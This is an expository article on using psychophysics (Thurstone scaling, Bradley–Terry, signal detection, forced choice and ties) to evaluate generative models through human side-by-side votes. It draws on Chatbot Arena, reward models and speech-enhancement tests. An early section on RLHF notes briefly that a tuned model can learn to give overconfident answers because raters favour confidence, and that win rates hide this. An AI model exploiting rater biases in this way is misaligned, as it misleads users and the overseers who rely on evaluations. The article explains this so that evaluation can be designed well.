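# Psychophysical Methods in the Human Evaluation of Generative Models

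## Side-by-side evaluation and what psychophysics studies

A generative model is a computer program that has learned from examples to produce new text, images, sound or video in response to a request, called a prompt. People often want to know which of two models is better, but there is usually no answer key for a summary, a poem or a picture. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the blog post that launched the best-known voting site for chatbots, gives the common reasoning that an assistant's tasks can be open-ended and a program to grade the replies is very hard to write, so evaluators typically resort to asking people to compare replies in pairs. In a side-by-side comparison, a person, called a rater, sees two outputs for the same prompt and says which is better. Each response is called a judgement.

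Psychophysics is the experimental study of how people judge stimuli, such as which of two weights is heavier or which of two lights is brighter. Psychophysicists have run trials in nearly the same form as side-by-side evaluations since the mid-nineteenth century, and they learned early that the answers depend on much besides the stimuli. Many of their remedies also suit the evaluation of generative models. The fit is incomplete because a psychophysicist normally knows the right answer, such as which weight is heavier, while no one has a right answer for which of two poems is better.

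### From prompt to recorded vote

In each trial, two models respond to a prompt that either the researcher fixed in advance or the rater types. Software shows the outputs side by side without the models' names, ideally in random left-right order, along with the question. It records the prompt, which model's output was on which side, who the rater was, and which output they chose. If raters choose model X's output over model Y's in 56 of 100 trials, X has a win rate of 56% and a preference margin (the win rate minus one half, written δ) of 0.06.

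A study by Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *TRIG*, follows this pattern closely. It tested which image generators produce the most realistic surface texture, such as fur, skin or fabric. On each trial, software drew one category of object, then two of ten image sources (eight generators and two sets of real photographs), then one image in that category from each source. It randomly assigned the two images to left and right. The participant pressed Left, Tie or Right without knowing the sources. Twenty-four people did 200 trials each, for a total of 4,800 judgements.

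Researchers differ most in the answers they allow. *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer* (2026), a study of software that repaints a photograph in the style of a given painting, deliberately left out a "no preference" button. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compared chatbot responses on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". NVIDIA's in-house comparison tool gives annotators five similar options and also lets them mark both outputs as bad or skip the match.

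The wording of the question matters as much as the response options. Participants in the style-transfer study answered three questions about every pair: which image better combined content and style, which better captured the style, and which better preserved the content. Across the study's twelve methods, the win rate on the first, overall question rose with the win rate on style and showed little relation to the win rate on content. A researcher who asked only the overall question would have measured something close to style preference without knowing it.

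### What the votes are for

Developers and outside testers use side-by-side votes to compare finished models and as training data. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which they call the dominant way of aligning large language models with human values. Annotators compare pairs of responses and indicate which they prefer, and a separate model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. The developers then train the language model further so that its outputs earn high predicted scores. A reward model is one kind of learned scorer, a model that predicts human judgements of outputs. Other learned scorers take the place of human raters in tests of finished models.

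Developers align a generative model by tuning it to behave as people want, most often using human judgements of its outputs. If raters share a bias, the model can learn in training to produce what they wrongly favour, and new raters with the same bias can then score those outputs too highly in testing.

Suppose raters tend to prefer the more confident of two answers, whether or not it is true. The reward model learns this tendency, the tuned model gives more confident answers, and its win rate against the old version rises. The win rate would not reveal the mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute this problem to the assumptions that each rater has a preference about the responses and that the task captures it. They accept that both assumptions hold well enough when one response is clearly better, but doubt them for value-laden or unfamiliar questions, where people may make up an answer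 because the form requires one.

### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena began as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. It opened in April 2023 and collected about 4,700 votes on nine models in its first week. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models by January 2024. The site has since become a large business, and it changed its name from LMArena to Arena in January 2026. In *$100M in eight months*, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, put the total at more than 82 million votes in June 2026.

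On Arena, a visitor enters a prompt and two anonymous models answer it. The visitor votes for the preferred response, and the site then reveals both names and draws new models for the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Chiang and colleagues describe a version in which an undecided visitor could also choose "tie" or "both are bad", or continue the conversation until they could pick a winner. Visitors can choose models by name elsewhere on the site, but Arena's *FAQ* states that only votes on anonymous models count towards the rankings. Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons.

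A laboratory would choose a stricter arrangement. Visitors write their own prompts, so two raters rarely judge the same pair of outputs, and Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. But the site gets prompts that people wanted answered, in quantities no laboratory could collect. Arena's *How It Works* tells visitors that their votes shape the public leaderboards and that the company also shares some of their feedback with developers to help them build better models.

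The top models now have very close scores. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly report on the rankings, gives the top three scores in mid-November 2026 as 1527, 1520 and 1513, with only two points between seventh and tenth place. Under the usual formula for Elo ratings, the chess-style scale these scores use, a seven-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of about 51%, and a two-point lead to 50.3%. A procedural fault that moved one vote in a hundred from one model to the other would have an effect as large as the gap between first and second place.

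### Fechner's problem

Gustav Fechner, a physicist and philosopher in Leipzig, founded psychophysics with his *Elemente der Psychophysik* of 1860. He wanted to know how the magnitude of a sensation relates to the magnitude of the physical stimulus that causes it. This is difficult because perceived magnitudes are private, as *Using simulation to disambiguate transducer and noise* puts it. An experimenter cannot observe how heavy an object feels to someone else and has to infer it from behaviour.

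Fechner got round this by using stimuli of known size and repeating the trial many times. In one of his methods, later called the method of right and wrong cases, the observer compares two nearly equal stimuli and says which seems greater, and the experimenter counts the correct answers. Suppose the weights are 100 and 104 grams. Picking the heavier one once shows almost nothing, since a guess succeeds half the time. But if the observer picks it on 75 trials in 100, and on 63 when the heavier weight is 102 grams and 91 when it is 108, the experimenter can plot a curve relating the difference in weight to the observer's ability to notice it. In *The Psychophysics of Movement* (1892), George Fullerton and James McKeen Cattell judged this the most accurate of the available methods, but warned that it needs at least 100 trials, and more if the observer has had little practice.

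Repeating trials does not settle what a response means, however, because observers who perceive the same thing can respond differently. Suppose two people each watch for a faint flash of light on 200 trials, 100 with a flash and 100 without. The first is cautious and says "yes" on 50 of the flash trials and 7 of the blank ones. The second says "yes" more readily, on 93 of the flash trials and 50 of the blank ones. If we counted only hits ("yes" responses on flash trials), the second person would seem much better at detecting the flash.

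Psychophysicists now analyse such data with signal detection theory, which leads to a different conclusion. *Signal detection in animal psychoacoustics* describes the theory's assumption that a stimulus produces a variable internal impression, which the observer compares with a cut-off, the criterion, before responding. Under that assumption, one can calculate sensitivity (d′), which is how well the observer separates the two kinds of trial regardless of any bias towards one response. The two observers here have the same d′, about 1.48, and differ only in their criterion. The assumptions generally hold in experiments on people, though not perfectly, since measured sensitivity sometimes changes with the task format.

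### Two stimuli or one

The flash experiment is a single-stimulus task, in which the observer classifies or rates one stimulus at a time. In a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) task, the observer gets two stimuli on every trial and must pick one. For example, the flash might appear in either the upper or the lower half of the screen, and the observer has to say which. A reluctance to say "yes" doesn't affect the choice, because both answers assert that there was a flash. On the standard model, the cautious observer and the liberal one would each get about 85 trials in 100 right.

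Some writers also use the name 2AFC for tasks with one stimulus and two permitted responses, such as "word" or "non-word". This obscures the key difference, which is that the participant's criterion can shift in one-stimulus tasks. Scores from the two kinds of task also can't be compared directly. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* gives the typical threshold as 50% "yes" responses in a yes–no task and 75% correct in forced choice, where guessing alone yields 50%.

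Evaluators of generative models use both formats. Asking whether a photograph is real or generated, or for a score from one to five, is a single-stimulus task. A side-by-side comparison has the form of 2AFC, though it is strictly 2AFC only if the rater cannot declare a tie. Chiang and colleagues chose comparison for Chatbot Arena because they saw no way to make a large crowd grade by the same standard. *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (2025) argues more generally that people struggle to rate quality consistently on an absolute scale but can reliably say which of two outputs is better.

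The response that wins a comparison may still be bad. The annotation procedure in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) addresses this by having annotators score each response alone for factual grounding, safety and format before they compare the responses side by side for overall preference.

### When no answer is correct

In the experiments with weights and flashes, the experimenter can mark every response right or wrong, but most side-by-side comparisons of generative models have no correct answer. If a rater prefers the shorter of two condolence letters, no measurement of the letters can show that the rater is mistaken. Percentage correct, the basic measure in classical psychophysics, therefore has no meaning in these comparisons. A win rate cannot replace it, because 60% for model X may mean that every rater slightly favours X, or that three raters in five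 strongly favour X and the other two strongly favour its rival.

Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the same rater gives the same answer again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days to judge pairs they had already seen, and in 68% of 75 comparisons they preferred the same response as before. Choosing at random would give 50%. The claim that people compare outputs reliably therefore needs some qualification, at least for this kind of material, although 75 comparisons are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

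Chiang and colleagues measured agreement between raters by having two graduate students re-judge a sample of Arena battles, checking facts as they went. The two agreed on 89.8% of the battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B and on 79.4% of those between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Ordinary users agreed with the students on 73% to 83%. These rates are high partly because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles. Leaving ties aside, two raters who voted for it as often as the students did, but independently of each other in each battle, would agree on about 79% of the first set and 76% of the second. Chiang and colleagues attributed the disagreements between the students mostly to prompts with no true answer, and the extra disagreement with ordinary users mostly to factual errors that the users had missed. A single set of votes can therefore mix differences of taste, which nobody should correct,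 with mistakes.

Neither kind of evidence shows that raters judged what the researcher intended. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and that each may be perfectly consistent in applying their own meaning.

Known-answer checks help a little because they add a few trials where the researcher knows what a sound judgement would be. Xu and colleagues included two sets of real photographs for this reason. Raters should find the sets equally realistic, so a strong preference for one would have suggested biased or careless judging. Both sets scored well above all eight generators. Because the answers to such checks are obvious, a rater who passes has shown attention and a grasp of the task but may still be unable to tell two good models apart.

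## How a choice between two outputs becomes a measurement

Fechner's method required stimuli of known size. The Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone removed this requirement in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), which showed how to turn people's choices between things such as handwriting specimens into distances on a scale. The Bradley–Terry model behind Arena's ratings is closely related to his method.

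### Thurstone's difference model

A person who compares the same two specimens on several occasions will sometimes reverse their choice. Thurstone concluded that a specimen's apparent excellence to the person judging it varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value. He left open whether the process behind this variation was mental, neural, chemical or electrical.

Suppose a rater compares outputs A and B. Each output evokes an internal value, which Thurstone treated as a random draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve). The two distributions have means μA and μB and the same standard deviation, σ. The rater chooses the output with the larger value. If μA is slightly higher than μB, the rater chooses A more often, but still chooses B when random variation makes its value higher.

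The win rate follows from the difference between the two values. The difference of two independent normal variables is itself normal. Its mean here is μA − μB and its variance is σ² + σ², so its standard deviation is σ√2. The rater chooses A when the difference is above zero, which happens with probability

P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB)/(σ√2)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. This is Case V, the simplest of five versions of Thurstone's law, and he recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling". In the full law each output has its own standard deviation, σA or σB, and the two noises can have a correlation r. The term σ√2 then becomes √(σA² + σB² − 2rσAσB).

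An evaluator uses the formula backwards. The votes give an estimate of P, and the inverse function Φ⁻¹ converts it into a distance: μA − μB = σ√2 × Φ⁻¹(P). Nobody can observe σ, so it serves as the unit of measurement. (The same √2 appears in the standard prediction of forced-choice performance from d′ in a single-stimulus task, which experiments have not always confirmed.)

### The Bradley–Terry model

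The bell curve is a choice, and other kinds of noise give other formulas. Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, derive the Bradley–Terry model by giving each output noise with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with one long tail. The difference between two such values has a logistic distribution, and the win rate becomes

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(λA − λB)),

where λA and λB are the scores of the two models. The odds of a win are P/(1 − P), and their natural logarithm, the log-odds, is simply λA − λB.

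Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley–Terry formula in 1928 in a study of chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts this history and shows that the formula also follows from the rule that odds multiply, without any assumption about noise. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1.

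Case V and Bradley–Terry usually give similar predictions. If A beats B in 64% of judgements and B beats C in 64%, Case V predicts that A will beat C in 76.3%, and Bradley–Terry predicts 76.0%. The difference matters only when results are very one-sided. If both rates are 90%, the predictions are 99.5% and 98.8%, so C would win about twice as often under Bradley–Terry. Few studies collect enough votes on such pairs to tell which model is right, and evaluators mostly choose between them for convenience.

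Developers also use the Bradley–Terry formula to train reward models, as Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, point out. The reward model gives a number, r, to each response to a prompt. For every pair in the training data, the developers compute the loss

−ln[1/(1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))],

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's actual choice. If the chosen response scores 0.58 higher than the rejected one, that probability is 0.64 and the loss is 0.45. If it scores 0.58 lower, the loss is 1.02. Training adjusts the reward model to make the average loss small. For a single pair on which annotators split 64 to 36, the average is smallest when the scores differ by 0.58. A reward is therefore a scale value in Thurstone's sense, and it depends on much the same assumptions.

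### One win rate on five scales

Different fields report the same result in different units. The table converts two win rates.

| Scale | Formula for a win rate p | p = 0.64 | p = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference margin (δ) | p − 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Thurstone's Case V, in units of σ | √2 × Φ⁻¹(p) | 0.51 | 1.81 |
| Just-objectionable differences | 1.4826 × Φ⁻¹(p) | 0.53 | 1.90 |
| Log-odds (Bradley–Terry) | ln(p/(1 − p)) | 0.58 | 2.20 |
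| Elo points | 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)) | 100 | 382 |

Elo points are log-odds multiplied by about 174, so a lead of 400 points means that the odds of a win are ten to one. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) uses them to score models on Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government. The average model gets 1000 points, which serves only as a reference.

The just-objectionable difference (JOD) comes from research on image quality. In *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017) define one JOD as the difference in quality that gives the better image a 75% win rate, halfway between guessing and certainty. They keep Thurstone's Case V and change only the size of the unit. Many earlier researchers had called the same unit a just-noticeable difference, which Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk thought misleading.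 A blurred photograph and a grainy one are visibly different, but they are zero JODs apart if they look equally far from perfect. The distinction applies even more strongly to generative models, where two stories about the same dragon may share hardly a sentence and still have a win rate of 50%.

All of these scales except the preference margin stretch out the extremes. A rise in the win rate from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 JOD, while a rise from 95% to 96% adds 0.16, so a small error in a lopsided win rate becomes a large error in distance. If all 30 raters choose the same output, the formula gives an infinite distance. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk deal with this by estimating all the scores together and adding a mild assumption that distances are finite. In their simulations, the simpler method of dropping unanimous pairs made the estimated distances too small. They found scaling especially unreliable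 when neighbouring items were more than two JODs apart, which means a win rate above 91%.

### A cycle of three models

The conversions are valid only if quality is a single dimension, the noise is equally large for every output and independent between outputs, and one judgement does not influence another. Raters must also have no side bias and must all place the outputs on the same scale.

Suppose A beats B in 64% of their comparisons, B beats C in 64% and C beats A in 64%. These preferences form a cycle, so they are intransitive, and no set of scores can reproduce them. The first two results put A ahead of C by 1.15 in log-odds, so A should win 76% of its comparisons with C, but it wins 36%.

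Software will fit the scores anyway. Hamilton and colleagues explain that in the Bradley–Terry model, the results affect the estimates only through each model's total number of wins. If every pair was compared equally often, the three models here have the same number of wins, so they get the same score and the predicted win rate is 50% for every pair. A reader of the ranking would see a three-way tie and have no reason to suspect that the votes within each pair were lopsided.

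Very different faults can produce these same votes. The raters may not share a scale, for example. One third might rank the models A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, with each rater following their own ranking on 92% of trials. Each rater is then nearly consistent, but in the pooled judgements A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 64% of the time. Thurstone thought it safe to pool a group's judgements unless the group was "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of a specimen.

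A single rater's choices can also form a cycle if quality has more than one dimension. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk note that this usually happens when the rater judges different pairs on different aspects of quality. Someone might choose A over B for accuracy, B over C for clarity and C over A for brevity.

Side bias can produce the cycle even when the three models are identical. If raters choose the left-hand output 64% of the time, and the software always puts A to the left of B, B to the left of C and C to the left of A, the result is the same three win rates. Chance can also produce a weaker cycle. With three identical models and an odd number of votes on each pair, the majorities form a cycle in a quarter of such studies. A researcher can rule out these two explanations by counterbalancing the sides and collecting more votes. To tell a divided group from inconsistent individuals, the researcher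 needs repeated judgements from the same raters.

Real groups do divide in their preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, reanalysed human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should hit. A mixture of three rankings fitted the answers better than a single average ranking, which hides the disagreement. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favoured sparing children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, favoured sparing doctors and executives over them. These were moral choices, though, and raters comparing two summaries may be less divided.

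Cycles seem to matter little in the Arena votes. Bakshi and colleagues tried models that allow intransitive win rates, and these predicted unseen votes hardly any better than plain Bradley–Terry did. That is reassuring about averages over many visitors and prompts, but cycles could still occur within one kind of prompt or one group of visitors and cancel out in the average.

### Unequal and shared noise

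Unequal noise cannot create a cycle of majorities in Thurstone's model, because the output with the higher mean always wins more than half the time, but it does distort the estimated distances between outputs. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone imagined three handwriting specimens, A, B and C, each harder to judge than the last, with the spread of opinion growing by half from each specimen to the next. He placed them so that B beat A in 71% of judgements and C beat B equally often. Case V would make the two distances equal, but the distance from B to C is one and a half times the distance from A to B.

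In his other example, B and C have the same mean, but opinions vary much more about C. Raters split evenly between B and C, yet B beats A in perhaps 90 to 95% of judgements and C beats A in only 70 to 80%. A generative model that is excellent on some prompts and poor on others would behave like C, with win rates closer to 50% than those of a steadier model with the same average quality.

Noise can also be shared between the two outputs. Thurstone suggested that a rater in a generous mood may see more merit than usual in both specimens. This shared noise cancels in the comparison, so the difference is less noisy and the rater picks the better one more often. He also described the reverse, where a fine specimen makes the other look worse, but expected that effect to be slight for complex material such as handwriting.

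Bakshi and colleagues looked for shared noise in 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024. They expected to find it between closely related models, such as two dated versions of one model, because these share most of their strengths and faults. For each kind of relationship, they estimated a multiplier on the log-odds calculated from the Bradley–Terry scores, setting it to 1 for unrelated models. The multiplier was 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. If unrelated models share no noise, 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between the noise in two versions of one model.

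Meta's Llama 3 illustrates the size of the error. The larger version beat the smaller in 64.7% of 7,797 non-tied head-to-head votes, but their results against other models implied a win rate of 60.3%. These rates correspond to leads of about 105 and 73 Elo points. A laboratory that used the scores to compare a new model with the old one would have underestimated the improvement by nearly a third.

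Correlated noise could explain this pattern, but so could differences in how much voters value features that related models share, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. The effect for versions is also smaller when ties stay in the analysis, with the multiplier falling from 1.37 to 1.21. Correcting for the effect hardly changes the order of the leaderboard, since about 89% of votes are between unrelated models.

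Thurstone recognized that a separate correlation cannot be estimated for every pair, because each pair adds an unknown correlation but only one observed win rate, which always leaves more unknowns than equations. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) avoids this problem by describing the correlations with a few numbers per chatbot. On held-out Arena votes, Bakshi and colleagues found that such a statistical model barely improved on plain Bradley–Terry. A few parameters based on which chatbots were related did better, though mostly by predicting ties.

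It is still unclear whether reward models have a similar problem. Their training pairs often contain two responses from the same model, which are as closely related as outputs can be. In an older set of human judgements of summaries, Bakshi and colleagues estimated a multiplier of 1.17 for such pairs, but the training portion of the data by itself did not show the effect.

The remaining assumption, that trials are independent, affects the error bars more than the scores. In the 2023–2024 Arena data, the variance of votes around the fitted win rates was 1.71 times what independent votes would produce. Repeated votes by the same people or a poor fit of the model could explain this, among other causes. The Compar:IA data contain no user identifiers, so Zilinskas and colleagues could not check whether a few frequent voters had influenced the results.

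### Adding terms for side, length and formatting

Some of these problems can go into the formula as extra terms. Bradley–Terry is a form of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each vote is one row of data. The model on the left gets +1 in its own column, the model on the right gets −1, and the outcome is 1 if the left one wins. The fitted coefficients are the models' scores. A constant term, b, then measures side bias:

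log-odds(left wins) = λ_left − λ_right + b.

Suppose A beats B in 68% of trials when A is on the left and in 60% when it is on the right. The log-odds of A winning are 0.75 and 0.41. Half their sum is 0.58, which is A's lead without side bias and corresponds to a win rate of 64%. Half their difference is 0.17, which is the bias toward the left side. With equal models, this bias would make the left output win 54% of the time. Separating A's lead from the side bias requires trials with A on each side.

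*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) uses one such constant for all the features it scores, and reports that giving each feature its own would barely change the results. Zilinskas and colleagues had little left-right bias to correct, because the left-hand model won 49.94% of the 137,293 non-tied French votes in Compar:IA.

Arena's style control works the same way. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes four added terms, for the length of the answer and for its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Each term starts from the difference between the two answers' values, divided by the sum of those values. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) therefore count as nearly equal, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens as very different, although both pairs differ by 20. LMSYS then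 normalised these figures to make the coefficients comparable.

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold. In the running example, if A's answers are longer than B's by one normalised unit, length accounts for 0.25 of A's 0.58 lead in the regression. The remaining 0.33 corresponds to a win rate of 58%. On the leaderboard of August 2024, the correction moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

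*RSI Arena* (2026) reports that style control has been the default view on Arena since May 2025. It applied the same method to its own votes and estimated the effect of length at 0.17 and 0.39 in two stages of voting, each with a wide margin of error. Arena's 0.249 therefore can't be assumed to hold for human preferences in general.

The coefficients are hard to interpret because the features occur together. Long answers tend to contain more lists and more bold text, so when LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Similarly, Zilinskas and colleagues found that an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 20% higher odds of winning when they adjusted only for formatting, but 11% higher odds when they also adjusted for length and measures of language.

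A harder problem is that style may be part of quality. A longer answer may win because it is thorough or only because it looks that way. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer longer and more accurate. The regression removes the advantage of length in either case, so Zilinskas and colleagues warn against treating an adjusted score as a measure of skill alone.

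They also checked whether adjustment brings the ranking closer to tests of ability that involve no voting. With the full set of adjustments, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. The ranking adjusted only for formatting agreed slightly less with each of the seven outside tests than the raw ranking did, but every difference was within the margin of error. In July 2026, Compar:IA's public leaderboard had GPT-5.3 in 47th place without style control and 1st with it. The seven tests give no reason to trust the adjusted rank more than the raw one. To settle the matter, researchers would have to vary the formatting while keeping the content fixed. Until then, the study's advice to publish both rankings is sensible.

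### What each number can support

Scale values are useful mainly because they let researchers compare models that were never paired directly. The 129 models in the 2023–2024 Arena data form 8,256 possible pairs, and only 2,650 of these had at least 50 non-tied votes, but scale values give a prediction for every pair. They also correct for the strength of a model's opponents. An average win rate does not, so a model can win 64% of its votes because it was paired with weak opponents. A researcher who already has a good idea of the order of five image generators can compare only the four neighbouring pairs, instead of all ten, and still place every generator on one scale.

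The scale has no natural zero. Tsukida and Gupta compare it to Fahrenheit and Celsius, where differences are meaningful but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Adding 500 points to every model's score would not change any predictions.

The distance is measured in units of noise, which includes disagreement between raters, so it doesn't show how much better one output is. If two letters are identical except for a spelling mistake that every rater notices, the correct letter wins every time and the distance is infinite, even though the difference is trivial. If half the raters love a painting and half detest it, it may score the same as a dull painting that nobody dislikes.

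A raw win rate does not depend on this theory. If raters chose A over B in 64% of judgements, that is true of those judgements whether or not quality has one dimension. The raw win rate is also the better guide for comparing one particular pair. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes between two related models gave their win rate to within three percentage points. An estimate from votes against other opponents stayed about 2.5 points off no matter how many votes it used.

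## Forced choice, ties and what an even split means

Raters can split evenly between two models for very different reasons, so a win rate of 50% does not by itself show that the models are equally good. The raters may be unable to tell the outputs apart, as with two recordings of a sentence that differ only by a faint hiss. They may notice a difference but not care about it, as with two summaries that give the same facts in a different order. Or they may care and disagree, as when half want a wedding speech to be funny and the other half want it to be moving.

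A comparison that forces raters to choose can give a 50% split either because listeners hear no difference between two models or because they disagree strongly about which is better. If they hear no difference between a large speech model and a small one, a developer can release the small one and save on computing. If they disagree strongly, either model will disappoint half of them, and the developer may do better to offer both.

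A single rater can also be torn. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) distinguishes indifference, where nothing the person values favours either option, from conflict, where strongly held priorities favour opposite options. In its runaway trolley example, most people would be indifferent between saving an old sandwich and a plastic bag. Someone choosing between their mother and 1,000 strangers is far from indifferent, but may find it just as hard to answer. A rater might be similarly torn between an accurate but cold reply to a frightened patient and a kind but vague one.

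### Noticing a difference and having a preference

Researchers can separate most of these causes by asking people both whether they can tell the same outputs apart and whether they prefer one. Jepsen and Jensen (2026), in *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, did this with software that removes noise from recorded speech. They ran 45 four-second noisy recordings through four systems and equalised the loudness of the results. They then compared the systems with one another and with the original clean speech, in ten pairs. Ninety-two volunteers took part online.

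Jepsen and Jensen measured discrimination with the triangle test, a standard method in food tasting. The listener hears three recordings, two of them identical, and picks the odd one out, guessing if necessary. Guesses are right a third of the time. The task does not involve judging quality, so a listener can succeed without liking either version.

In a separate block of trials, listeners heard two versions of a recording and chose the one they would prefer for everyday listening, or "no preference". Jepsen and Jensen call a response decisive if the listener chose either version. Each listener did 30 trials of each kind and, where possible, did not get the same pair of recordings in both blocks.

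The combined results point to the cause of an even split:

| Cause of a 50% win rate | Correct in the triangle test | "No preference" responses | Remaining votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters cannot tell the outputs apart | About one third | Many | Few, evenly split |
| Raters notice a difference but do not care | Well above one third | Many | Few, evenly split |
| Raters care but disagree | Well above one third | Few | Many, evenly split |

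In this design, a torn rater would probably choose "no preference" and look indifferent. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "I can't decide" would help distinguish torn raters from indifferent ones.

Listeners found the odd one out in 1,775 of 2,541 triangle trials, or 70%, where guessing alone would have given about 847. They gave a decisive answer in 68% of preference trials. These two percentages look almost equal, but the first includes lucky guesses. A common way to remove them is to assume that people either detect the difference or guess blindly. Men, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons*, interpret 75% correct in 2AFC this way: half the observers detect the better image, and the other half guess and are right half the time. For the triangle test, the same reasoning gives

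share correct = 1/3 + (2/3 × share detected),

so 70% correct means that listeners detected the difference in about 55% of trials.

Listeners therefore expressed a preference more often than they detected a difference. This may be because the triangle test is harder, since the listener has to keep three recordings in mind. Some people may also have stated a preference between recordings that sounded the same to them. The study cannot separate these explanations because it had no preference trials with two identical recordings. Adding a few would have shown how often listeners state a preference between such pairs.

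Listeners were best at telling the system StoRM from clean speech, averaging 83% correct, and worst at telling MambAttention from MeanFlowSE, averaging 56%. Even 56% is well above one third, so an even preference split between any two of these systems could not mean that they always sounded the same.

StoRM and MeanFlowSE come close to the case where people notice a difference but do not care. Only 51% of responses to this pair were decisive, the lowest share of any pair, and neither system had a clear lead. MambAttention and clean speech also came out even on average, but more than half of the responses to that pair must have been decisive, so many listeners did have a preference but disagreed about which was better.

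These votes could cancel out even if listeners agreed on every recording, because they could all prefer the clean speech for half the recordings and MambAttention for the other half. Discrimination did vary by recording, with the share of correct answers ranging from 34%, which is no better than guessing, to 100%. Some of this range is chance, because each pair had only about 19 triangle judgements per recording. Jepsen and Jensen also tested different pairs on different recordings, so their ranking of the pairs is approximate. To find out whether an even split comes from differences between listeners or between recordings, many listeners would have to judge the same outputs.

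### What automatic metrics predict

Engineers often replace listening tests with automatic quality metrics. Jepsen and Jensen checked whether the difference between two systems' scores predicted any of the three human results. In the table below, 1 would mean that the score differences ranked the pairs of recordings as the listeners did, and 0 would mean that there was no relation.

| Metric | Listeners notice a difference | Listeners have a preference | Which one they prefer |
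|---|---|---|---|
| SQUIM's estimate of STOI | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| SCOREQ | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Distill-MOS | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| SI-SDR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| PESQ | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.31 |

The top three are learned models that need only the processed recording. SI-SDR and PESQ compare the processed recording with the clean original. PESQ is among the most widely used metrics in this field, but the gap between two PESQ scores barely predicted whether listeners could hear a difference.

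The comparison is somewhat unfair to PESQ and SI-SDR. For these metrics, Jepsen and Jensen had to leave out pairs that included the clean speech, which removed some of the most audible differences. A narrower range usually weakens a correlation, but it cannot explain the whole gap here, because ESTOI had the same restriction and still reached a correlation of 0.43 with whether listeners noticed a difference.

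SI-SDR shows why the three results need separate checks. It was moderately good at predicting which version listeners preferred but poor at predicting whether they noticed a difference or had any preference. A developer who relied on it might often identify the preferred version in comparisons where few listeners had a preference.

### Guessing when the choice is forced

Most side-by-side evaluations do not include a discrimination test. Many also do not allow "no preference", so undecided raters have to guess. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) describes how these guesses affect the results.

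García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana start from Thurstone's model, in which the rater's choice depends on whether D, the internal value of the right-hand output minus that of the left-hand output, is above or below zero. They replace this single cut-off with two, c₁ and c₂. The rater judges the left output better if D is below c₁ and the right output better if D is above c₂. Values of D between c₁ and c₂ form a zone of indecision.

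If the noise in each value has a standard deviation of 1 and the right-hand output is better by m on average, then

P(undecided) = Φ((c₂ − m)/√2) − Φ((c₁ − m)/√2).

If g is the share of guesses that go to the right, a forced choice gives

P(right) = P(D > c₂) + g × P(undecided).

Nothing requires g to be one half. Some people habitually press the right-hand key when they are unsure, and others the left.

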